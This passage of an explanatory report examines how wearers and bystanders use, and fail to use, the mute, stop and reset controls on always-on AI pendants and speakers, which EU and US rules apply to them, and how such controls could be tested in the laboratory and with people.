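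These were first reactions during visits of about 90 minutes, and the researchers didn't study how people would use the controls over time. The evidence that people actually unplug their speakers is also weaker than their stated opinions suggest. Do and colleagues write that many people power off their speakers when they want to be sure nobody is listening. But the nine owners in the 2017 study described what they would do, and no one recorded unplugging a speaker for privacy during the diary week. The Saudi interviews are better evidence that some people do it, though they rely on self-reports.

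### Taking the device off

Taking off a pendant is the nearest equivalent to unplugging it. The study that examined this most closely used The Pen, a press-to-ask assistant that Tussa and Heredia built to look like a pen tucked behind the ear. It has a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a small motor that vibrates to show what the device is doing. The wearer presses it once to take a photo and holds it down to ask a question.

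Tussa and Heredia wanted wearing the device to mark each period of use. They told six first-time users, aged 18 to 53, that putting it on started a session and taking it off ended one. The tasks were reading or studying, and brainstorming at a whiteboard. Sessions lasted 12 to 30 minutes. Participants asked for help whenever they wanted it, then completed a survey and wrote reflections.

Participants consistently saw taking the device off as the end of a session. It felt definitive and relieved any sense that the device was still involved. Putting the device on was a less clear start. One participant felt that a session had begun only after pressing the device, and participants looked for a sound or vibration to confirm that it was active.

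The researchers had told participants what removing the device meant, so their agreement isn't surprising. But participants didn't consistently accept an equally clear instruction about putting it on, and this difference is more informative than either result alone. With six people and such short sessions, the study still offers only a good hypothesis about how wearers would behave over months.

The study measured what removal meant to people and did not test whether it switched anything off. Tussa and Heredia list no sensor that detects whether someone is wearing the device. The same feeling of finality could mislead someone who takes off an always-on pendant, because the pendant may keep recording from a table or a pocket.

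Some devices stop when the wearer takes them off. *SocialPulse* (2026) describes a research smartwatch that detects social interactions and stops sensing when it leaves the wrist. The microphone on Amazon's Echo Buds earphones is on by default and stays on until the wearer mutes it or takes out both buds, according to Amazon's *Mute the Microphone on Echo Buds with the Alexa App*. People often take out one earphone to talk to someone, and a companion who sees this could reasonably but wrongly assume that the device has stopped listening.

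Removal is harder to detect on a pendant than on a watch or an earphone, because a pendant hangs over clothing and may never touch the skin. A motion sensor could detect a pendant lying still on a desk but might not distinguish one worn by someone walking from one carried in a swinging handbag. A clasp that breaks an electrical contact when it opens would be more reliable, though some wearers would pull the cord over their head without opening it.

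### Friend and the handbag

Some wearers of the first Friend pendant put it away because they couldn't turn it off. In Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day*, Amanda Caswell says she wore it nearly everywhere for a week. "There's no off button, so it just stays on," she wrote. Its constant listening sometimes felt awkward in public, and she would take it off and put it in her purse.

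Roytburg also put hers in a bag, but out of frustration, after the pendant failed to give her useful advice about her break-up. Someone who saw only that both women had put their pendants away couldn't tell that one was uncomfortable about being monitored and the other was fed up with the assistant.

Putting the pendant in a bag doesn't reliably solve either problem. Fabric muffles speech but may not block it, and the pendant can still send messages to the phone. Muffling might even prompt more messages, since Roytburg's pendant asked whether everything was all right when she was quiet.

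It is unclear whether the 2026 version has an off control. Popa's account of the relaunch covers the speaker, the price and the memory subscription but doesn't mention a mute or an off button. Adding a software mute wouldn't break the company's pledge never to release an update that erases who a companion has become. Wearers need a mute more than before because the pendant can now talk, and it can interrupt them even from inside a handbag.

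### What nobody has counted

No published logs or field studies appear to count how often wearers mute, pause or reset an always-on assistant. Companies may have some of these numbers, because a phone app can record each change in the device's state.

The closest field measure of how much people use off and mute controls is how much data they delete afterward. In *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 people wore an always-on smartwatch during their normal activities for seven to ten days. The watch detected speech and sent clips of two or three minutes for transcription. At the end, participants reviewed their transcripts on a website and removed anything they didn't want to share. On average, they removed 0.16% of the data.

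The low deletion rate suggests that participants found little in the transcripts worth withholding from the researchers, but it doesn't show how often they would have muted the watch. People who agree to wear a recorder for $100 are probably more relaxed about recording than most, and participants knew in advance that they could delete things later. They may also have changed what they said, taken the watch off before a sensitive conversation, or missed things while skimming a long transcript, none of which would appear in the deletion rate.

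### Whether people don't need the controls or can't use them

Low use of mute controls may mean that people don't often want to mute their devices, or that they want to but distrust the control, forget about it or find it too hard to reach.

In the 2017 study, six of the 17 owners either didn't know about the mute button or didn't know how it worked, so their failure to use it isn't evidence of whether they needed it. Four owners said that having to press a button would defeat the purpose of a hands-free speaker. Some wanted a different control, such as a private mode like the one in a web browser. One suggested telling Alexa not to collect information for a set number of hours, so the owner wouldn't have to remember to turn it back on.

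Distrust of the mute button is a good explanation for why people prefer unplugging the device to muting it, but a weaker one for why they do neither. An owner who wants privacy but doubts the button can still pull the plug, yet nobody's diary mentioned doing either. The owner who understood electricity but not the button is also on the paper's list of people who had been unaware of the button, so distrust can't have stopped that person from pressing it.

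The diaries therefore suggest that these owners felt little need for privacy from their speakers that week. But they had all chosen to keep a speaker at home. Lau and colleagues also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying one and decided against it, eight of them because of privacy. The people who would have muted most may never have bought a speaker. The same is probably true of pendants, so low use of off and mute controls among wearers wouldn't show that the public is comfortable with the devices.

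People should need to mute an always-on pendant more than a smart speaker, because the pendant records ordinary conversation and not just requests. The control is also closer. If having to walk to the speaker is the main reason its owners don't mute it, pendant wearers should mute much more often. If they don't, that would suggest forgetting, distrust or a lack of need.

Researchers could separate these explanations in a field study by asking wearers at random moments whether they would prefer the device off, and comparing their answers with its actual state. They could also give some wearers an improved control and see whether those wearers use it more.

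| Explanation for low use | What wearers would report | Change that should increase use |
|---|---|---|
| No need | They rarely want the device off | None would make much difference |
| Distrust | They want it off, and take it off or leave it behind instead of muting it | A cut-off they can see |
| Forgetting | They realise they want it off only when someone asks | A reminder, or a mute that ends after a set time |
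| Difficulty reaching it | They already know they want it off, but it is still on | A button outside the clothing |

The questions would remind people to mute, so the study would need a comparison group that wasn't asked. It would also have to record when wearers took the device off, put it in a bag or disconnected the phone. A log of button presses alone would not have shown Caswell's attempt to stop Friend from listening by putting it in her purse.

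### Bystanders have to ask

Bystanders usually have no off or mute control of their own. In *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant* (Liou), Limitless tells people they can ask the wearer to turn the pendant off if they prefer not to be recorded. The company's terms require wearers to tell people about the recording and get their consent before it starts, so bystanders depend on the wearer to follow those terms.

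Bystanders can't ask a wearer to turn the device off until they notice it and realise that it records. Some people who saw Caswell's Friend necklace thought it was a fashion statement or a health device. In New York, where Friend had covered the subway in advertisements, strangers stopped Roytburg three times to ask about hers. She doesn't report that any of them asked her to turn it off.

Asking someone to turn off a device can also be awkward or risky. A junior employee may not want to challenge a manager who is wearing a pendant, and a guest may not want to seem rude. One Saudi participant recalled that a female visitor was uncomfortable near a smart speaker with a camera. Another switched his speaker off when someone came into his room, which spared the visitor from asking.

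Some evidence suggests that wearers would cooperate. A 2019 study of smart-speaker users found that "people seem more protective of the privacy of others" than of their own, according to *Award-Winning Paper*, the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the study. But this finding is about attitudes towards speakers at home, and it doesn't show how often wearers would interrupt a meeting to switch off a device they were using for notes. Some speaker owners have also used privacy controls to monitor other people. One owner in the 2017 study reviewed the recordings to find out what house-sitters had been asking.

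When a wearer agrees to stop recording, this doesn't erase what the device has already recorded. By the time someone asks, a Limitless Pendant may already have recorded their voice, and the app may help the wearer recognise the same speaker in later recordings. The wearer decides whether to keep or delete the recordings. Limitless advises bystanders with concerns to contact the person who recorded them, which is difficult if that person was a stranger on a train.

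In the smartwatch study, 43% of the utterances in the final data came from someone other than the wearer, but the wearers reviewed the transcripts and chose what to remove. The researchers had told wearers to get consent before each conversation. People who consented still had to rely on the wearer to delete anything they later regretted saying.

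## Requirements and tests before release

No EU law appears to require a mute button on an always-on pendant. From December 2027, EU law will require stop controls on some AI systems and a reset on most connected products. Otherwise, makers decide which controls to provide and how thoroughly to test them.

### The stop-button clause in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which carries the text in force since July 2026, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override or reverse its output and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

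The clause is less strict than it sounds, because it applies "as appropriate and proportionate", sets no time limit, and would probably allow a spoken command or an app setting instead of a button. It also assumes an organisation that assigns someone to oversee the system, which fits a hospital better than an individual wearer. For an assistant that runs tasks, the most useful words are "safe state", because an abrupt stop that left a booking half-changed would be hard to call safe.

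Most consumer wearables fall outside the clause because they aren't high-risk. One route to high-risk status is through EU product law. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies this way only if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or a regulated product itself, and the product must need an outside assessment before sale.

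A pendant might meet the condition about outside assessment. It is radio equipment, which the Act covers, and the Commission also counts a product as meeting the condition if its maker may assess it without an outside body only by following official standards. The EU's radio rules set that limit for cybersecurity.

However, the AI in a note-taking pendant is unlikely to be a safety component. To qualify, it must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure must endanger them. The Commission excludes reputational harm, purely financial loss and inconvenience. A pendant that sent a private conversation to the wearer's manager would therefore not be dangerous in the legal sense, even if the wearer lost their job as a result. The Commission reaches a similar conclusion about a smart thermostat, also radio equipment, whose failure would cause only discomfort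 or higher bills.

The guidelines are a draft from May 2026, but a later amendment to the Act supports the same reading. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, states that functions intended solely for user assistance or convenience are not safety functions. A pendant sold to remind people to take their medicine would be a harder case, because a missed dose can endanger health.

A wearable can also be high-risk because of its purpose. The Act's high-risk list includes emotion recognition from biometric data such as voice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate, which is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. AI companions are not on the list as such.

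Two pendants could therefore send the same message, such as the one Friend sent Roytburg about the "intense" vibe, and face different legal duties depending on how they produced it. If the software works only from the words in a transcript, it is probably outside the category. If the maker designed it to infer mood from tone of voice, it is probably high-risk and needs a way to stop it.

These duties don't apply yet, because the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components. If a maker sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company could launch a mood-sensing pendant in November 2027 and sell it for years without a stop control, even though a rival product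 launched a month later would need one.

### Reset, deletion and the radio standards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is more relevant to an ordinary pendant because it covers most products that connect to a network, whether or not they contain AI. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, a maker must let users reset the product to its original state and "securely and easily remove on a permanent basis all data and settings". The instructions must explain how to remove user data before disposing of the product.

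"All data" could include data stored off the device. Under the Act, a maker's own remote processing counts as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. That plausibly includes transcripts and memories on the company's server, which a factory reset usually leaves in place. A maker might comply by offering a second command that deletes them, but a five-press reset that clears only the wristband would probably not be enough.

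The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including in older products. They would probably have to report a flaw that attackers were using to secretly unmute people's pendants. A company that breaks the Act's core requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

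Most makers will be able to assess their own products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the categories that face stricter procedures, including wearables that monitor health, wearables for children under 14, and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. A pendant that only takes notes seems to fall outside these categories. A pendant that also controls the lights at home is harder to classify, because the category depends on a product's core function rather than everything it can do.

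For now, a new pendant in the EU falls under the rules for radio equipment. Their cybersecurity requirements took effect on 1 August 2025, and the EN 18031 standards give makers a recognised way to meet them. The title of part 2, as the European Commission lists it, names wearable radio equipment.

iTeh Standards' *EN 18031-2:2024* (2024) describes part 2 as covering data deletion, informing users, and documentation of what the equipment can sense. A maker following it should therefore document that the pendant has a microphone. BSI (2025), a British standards and testing organisation, lists the mechanisms in all three parts of the series, from access control to logging. None is a mute or a stop.

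The standards also determine who checks the product. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains that a maker may assess its own product only if it follows the relevant standard and no exception applies. One exception covers products that let users go without a password. Another, on software updates under part 3, which deals with fraud and financial assets, makes an outside assessment mandatory. An assistant that can spend the wearer's money may therefore need closer scrutiny than one that only takes notes, though the assessor would check security, not how quickly a purchase can be cancelled.

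### ISO/IEC TS 8200 and US law

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether people can observe and change a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, how uncertainty during that handover is handled, and how to verify all this.

A tester applying the specification to a pendant would check that the button works, that the wearer can tell what state the device is in, and that the device behaves predictably if Bluetooth drops just after the wearer cancels a task. The specification is general, so a maker would still have to choose its own time limits and pass marks.

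The United States appears to have no federal equivalent of the EU's reset and deletion duties, and no state law that specifically requires a mute or stop control on AI wearables. Recording laws affect wearers more directly. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, while California and several other states require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Even under the more permissive federal rule, an always-on pendant can create legal problems if it picks up a private conversation between two other people. Wearers therefore need a working mute, but these laws don't require makers to provide one.

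The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act when a control doesn't do what a company claims. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and undermined parents' deletion requests. A company that advertised a hardware mute but shipped a software one could face a similar case.

### What makers have published

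No maker of an always-on wearable appears to have published test results for its mute, stop or reset controls. The instructions cover which button to press and what should happen, but not how often the control works.

The closest things to public test evidence are Nabu Casa's circuit design, which lets other people test its mute switch, and Meta's claim about its recording light, which comes without numbers. Amazon has presumably gathered useful evidence by reviewing other companies' mute-light circuits, but it hasn't released it.

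Makers probably test their buttons, if only because faulty ones lead to returns. The Cyber Resilience Act will also require them to keep reports of the tests that show their products meet its requirements. But those reports go into a technical file for national authorities, and customers have no right to see them. Independent laboratories could give customers some of this information by testing products bought in shops.

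### Testing every control in every state

A demonstration usually shows a control working on an idle device with a full battery and a good connection. Wearers also need the control to work when the device is busy or broken, so the plan below tests each control in eight states. The expected results are proposals and don't come from any standard.

| State | Mute | Stop | Power off or factory reset | How to check |
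|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | The microphone cuts out and the indicator changes | Nothing starts | All activity ends; a reset also erases stored sound | Measure the microphone's electrical lines |
| Recording | The device keeps nothing said after the press | Recording ends, and a second press doesn't restart it | Recording ends; a reset also erases sound not yet uploaded | Play a voice counting the seconds and find the last number in the transcript |
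| Speaking | The microphone cuts out, though speech may continue | Silence within 0.2 seconds, with no resumption | Silence | Record the press and the speech with a separate microphone |
| Running a task | The task continues | No new step starts, and the app lists completed steps | The task does what the instructions promise | Connect test email, calendar and payment accounts that log each action |
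| Updating | The microphone stays off through the restart | Speech and tasks stay stopped afterwards | The device finishes the update or restores the old software; a reset waits | Measure the microphone lines throughout |
| Offline | Works as usual | Speech ends, and the device warns that it can't reach server tasks | The device clears itself, and the app shows server deletion as pending | Reconnect and look for late uploads |
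| Frozen | A hardware mute still works; a software mute may not | May fail | A long hold forces the device off; a reset waits for the restart | Load test firmware that halts the processor |
| Nearly flat | The device is still muted after it dies and recharges | Works until shutdown | A reset either finishes or doesn't start | Replace the battery with an adjustable power supply |

Some current products would fail parts of this plan by design. On Bee, for example, a second press restarts recording. A buyer might reasonably accept that, but the test report should still include it.

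Updates need particular care because a restart can erase the mute setting. If the device stores that setting only in working memory, it may restart with its microphone on, perhaps at night when nobody is looking at the light. Testers should mute the device both before and during the update.

If the processor freezes, the recording light and the microphone may both stay in whatever state they were in, or the microphone's analog-to-digital converter may keep running while the light is off. The maker needs special firmware to test for this, because an outside laboratory can't easily freeze a finished product at a chosen moment.

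When the battery is nearly flat, the worst case is a reset that stops halfway. The device might have erased its pairing with the owner's phone but not the recordings, leaving the owner unable to connect and finish the reset. Testers can cut the power at different points during the reset, then check what remains on the storage chip.

Makers also need a test in which nobody presses anything. The plan above would have missed the Google Home Mini fault, in which the touch control activated without being touched. A tester could put the pendant on a moving dummy with a bag strap, a damp shirt and a coat, and count how often it changes state. If it never does so in 300 hours, and unprompted changes occur at a steady random rate, the true rate is probably below one per 100 hours.

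### Measuring the microphone and the network

To check a mute electrically, a tester opens the case and attaches an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, to the microphone's power, clock and data lines. A hardware mute that cuts the power should bring the power line close to zero volts. The tester also checks the clock line in case some current reaches the microphone through it. If the mute breaks only the data line, the tester has to measure on the processor's side of the break.

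With a software mute, all three lines may look the same before and after the press. That doesn't mean the mute has failed, but the tester then needs evidence from later in the signal chain. The tester should also try to undo the mute from the phone app, from the maker's server and with a firmware update. If any of these turns the microphone back on, it isn't a hardware mute, regardless of the earlier voltage reading.

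Opening the case can damage the water seal and the antenna, so opened units are no use for other tests. A maker can avoid this by adding test contacts to a few early units. Measuring the whole device's battery current is less intrusive but less reliable, because a microphone often draws under a milliamp and the radio's current varies by much more than that.

A tester can check for leaks by monitoring network traffic from the device or the phone. Encryption normally hides the content of the data, but not its amount or timing. The tester mutes the device, plays an hour of speech beside it, and compares the traffic with that of a silent hour. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second, a plausible rate for voice, comes to about 120 kilobytes a minute, so an extra seven megabytes over the hour would be strong evidence of a leak.

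This comparison works much less well if the phone turns speech into text before sending it. A minute of speech, at 150 words, is only about 900 bytes of text, which could easily go unnoticed among routine messages such as battery reports. Uploads may also be delayed, so the capture should continue for at least a day after the device is unmuted. A wearable with its own mobile connection bypasses the laboratory's Wi-Fi, so its traffic is harder to capture without the maker's help.

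As a simple additional test, the tester can say something distinctive near the muted device, such as "the purple ladder is in Lisbon", and later search the transcripts and summaries for it and ask the assistant where the ladder is. If the assistant answers "Lisbon", the mute failed. If it can't answer, that is weaker evidence that the mute worked, because the company could have received the sentence without showing it to the user.

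### How many trials are enough

Suppose a control fails with probability *p* each time, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system obeys the stop command in every trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. For 20 trials, the exact limit is 13.9%. Xiao and Cossovich's robotic arm halted on all 20 stop commands, but a system that failed to halt on one command in eight would still halt on all 20 about 7% of the time.

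The table applies the formula to someone who uses a control ten times a day.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures for that wearer at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | More than one a day |
| 59 | 5.0% | One every two days |
| 100 | 3.0% | One every three or four days |
| 299 | 1.0% | One every ten days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | One every 100 days |

Testers need at least 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a control fails less than 1% of the time. That may be more than enough for a control that silences small talk, but a 1% failure rate is still high for a lawyer who mutes a pendant before every client meeting.

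Testing mute, stop, power-off and reset in all eight states takes 9,568 trials, with 299 for each of the 32 combinations. At 30 seconds a trial, a machine with a mechanical finger would need about 80 hours. Resets take longer, so a maker could reasonably test them fewer times. It makes sense to try every combination five times first, because a fault that occurs half the time has a 97% chance of appearing in five trials, and many software faults occur every time.

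Even good controls will sometimes fail a test this strict. If a control fails once in 1,000 presses, there is about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Across all 32 combinations, the maker should expect around ten failures in total. It can't repeat a failed test until it gets a perfect run, because a bad control would eventually pass too. The maker could instead decide beforehand to run 473 trials and allow one failure, which would also support a failure rate below 1%.

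The formula assumes that the trials represent real use, which is usually its weakest assumption. If one pendant in 20 leaves the factory with a faulty switch, a laboratory that tests a single pendant has a 95% chance of missing the problem, however many times it presses the switch. It would need to test 59 pendants to reduce that chance below 5%. Before testing, some of them should go through the equivalent of a year's sweat, drops and button presses.

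Test results may also stop applying after a firmware update, which could change a software mute or the timing of a button press, as happened with the Limitless Pendant's reset instructions. The maker should therefore repeat the software tests before releasing each update. A mechanical cut-off needs retesting only when the hardware changes.

### Testing with people

Having a machine press a button 299 times doesn't show whether a flustered wearer will find it. Medical-device makers have long faced this problem. The FDA's 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* recommends identifying critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, and watching representative users try them in realistic conditions. Participants should get only the training that real users would get, and testers should investigate near misses as well as failures.

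The guidance's method would work well for an ordinary pendant, although the guidance doesn't cover one. The critical tasks might be silencing an unwanted remark, muting before a private conversation, cancelling a message and erasing the device before selling it. For each task, testers would record the time taken, any wrong presses, and whether the wearer could tell afterwards if the microphone was on. It would count as a partial failure if the wearer muted the pendant but thought it was still recording.

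Startled wearers are the hardest to test fairly, because people who expect an interruption aren't startled by it. Participants could agree in advance to an unspecified surprise and then hold a mock job interview in an invented role. Partway through, the pendant reveals something embarrassing about the character. Participants then rush for the button as they realistically would, without having their own secrets exposed. The test works only once per person, so it needs many participants.

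Walking trials are easier to arrange. Participants carry a bag along a route with stairs and a door, once with the pendant outside their coat and once with it underneath. They then repeat some tasks in winter gloves, which may stop a touch surface from working and make a small slide switch hard to grip. These trials would also measure how long a wearer takes to notice a remark and reach the control, which can now only be guessed.

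Disabled wearers need their own test groups, not one or two places in a general sample. A tremor can turn one press into three, and arthritis can make a long hold painful. People with low vision may miss the light, and people with hearing loss may miss the chime. A spoken control may never work for some people, as DeVries and colleagues found with Alexa. People with memory loss should repeat the test after a week without practice, since they may have forgotten a press pattern they learned easily on the first day.

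The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, which is a reasonable number for finding common problems. If a fault affects one wearer in ten, at least one of 15 participants has a 79% chance of encountering it. For a fault that affects one in 20, the chance is only 54%. Even if all 15 succeed, up to 18% of similar wearers could still fail, so a test of this size can't show that a control is dependable.

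Small laboratory studies have other gaps that more participants wouldn't close. In the VoiceGuard tests, for example, Xiao spoke all 60 commands used to check whether the system understood requests. Such tests can't show how the system handles a stranger's accent or a weak voice. The researchers' planned study with wheelchair users was awaiting ethical approval.

Laboratory sessions also end before people forget what the lights mean or stop noticing them. Participants know that the researcher wants them to press the button, whereas a junior employee may hesitate to touch a pendant while the manager is talking. Volunteers for a study of AI wearables are probably more comfortable with the technology than bystanders are.

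A field trial could cover some of this. It would show which faults happen outside the laboratory and how many wearers they affect. If 100 people wore a pendant for a month and used its controls ten times a day, that would give about 30,000 presses with coats on, in kitchens and in meetings. The presses wouldn't be independent, because one person with a loose button could account for most of the failures.

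The trial would also need a record that doesn't depend on the software under test, because a device's own log can be wrong, as the Home Mini's was. Researchers could fit each pendant with a small separate chip that records the voltage on the microphone's power line and each movement of the button, but no sound. They could then compare this record with the device's log and with what the wearer believed.
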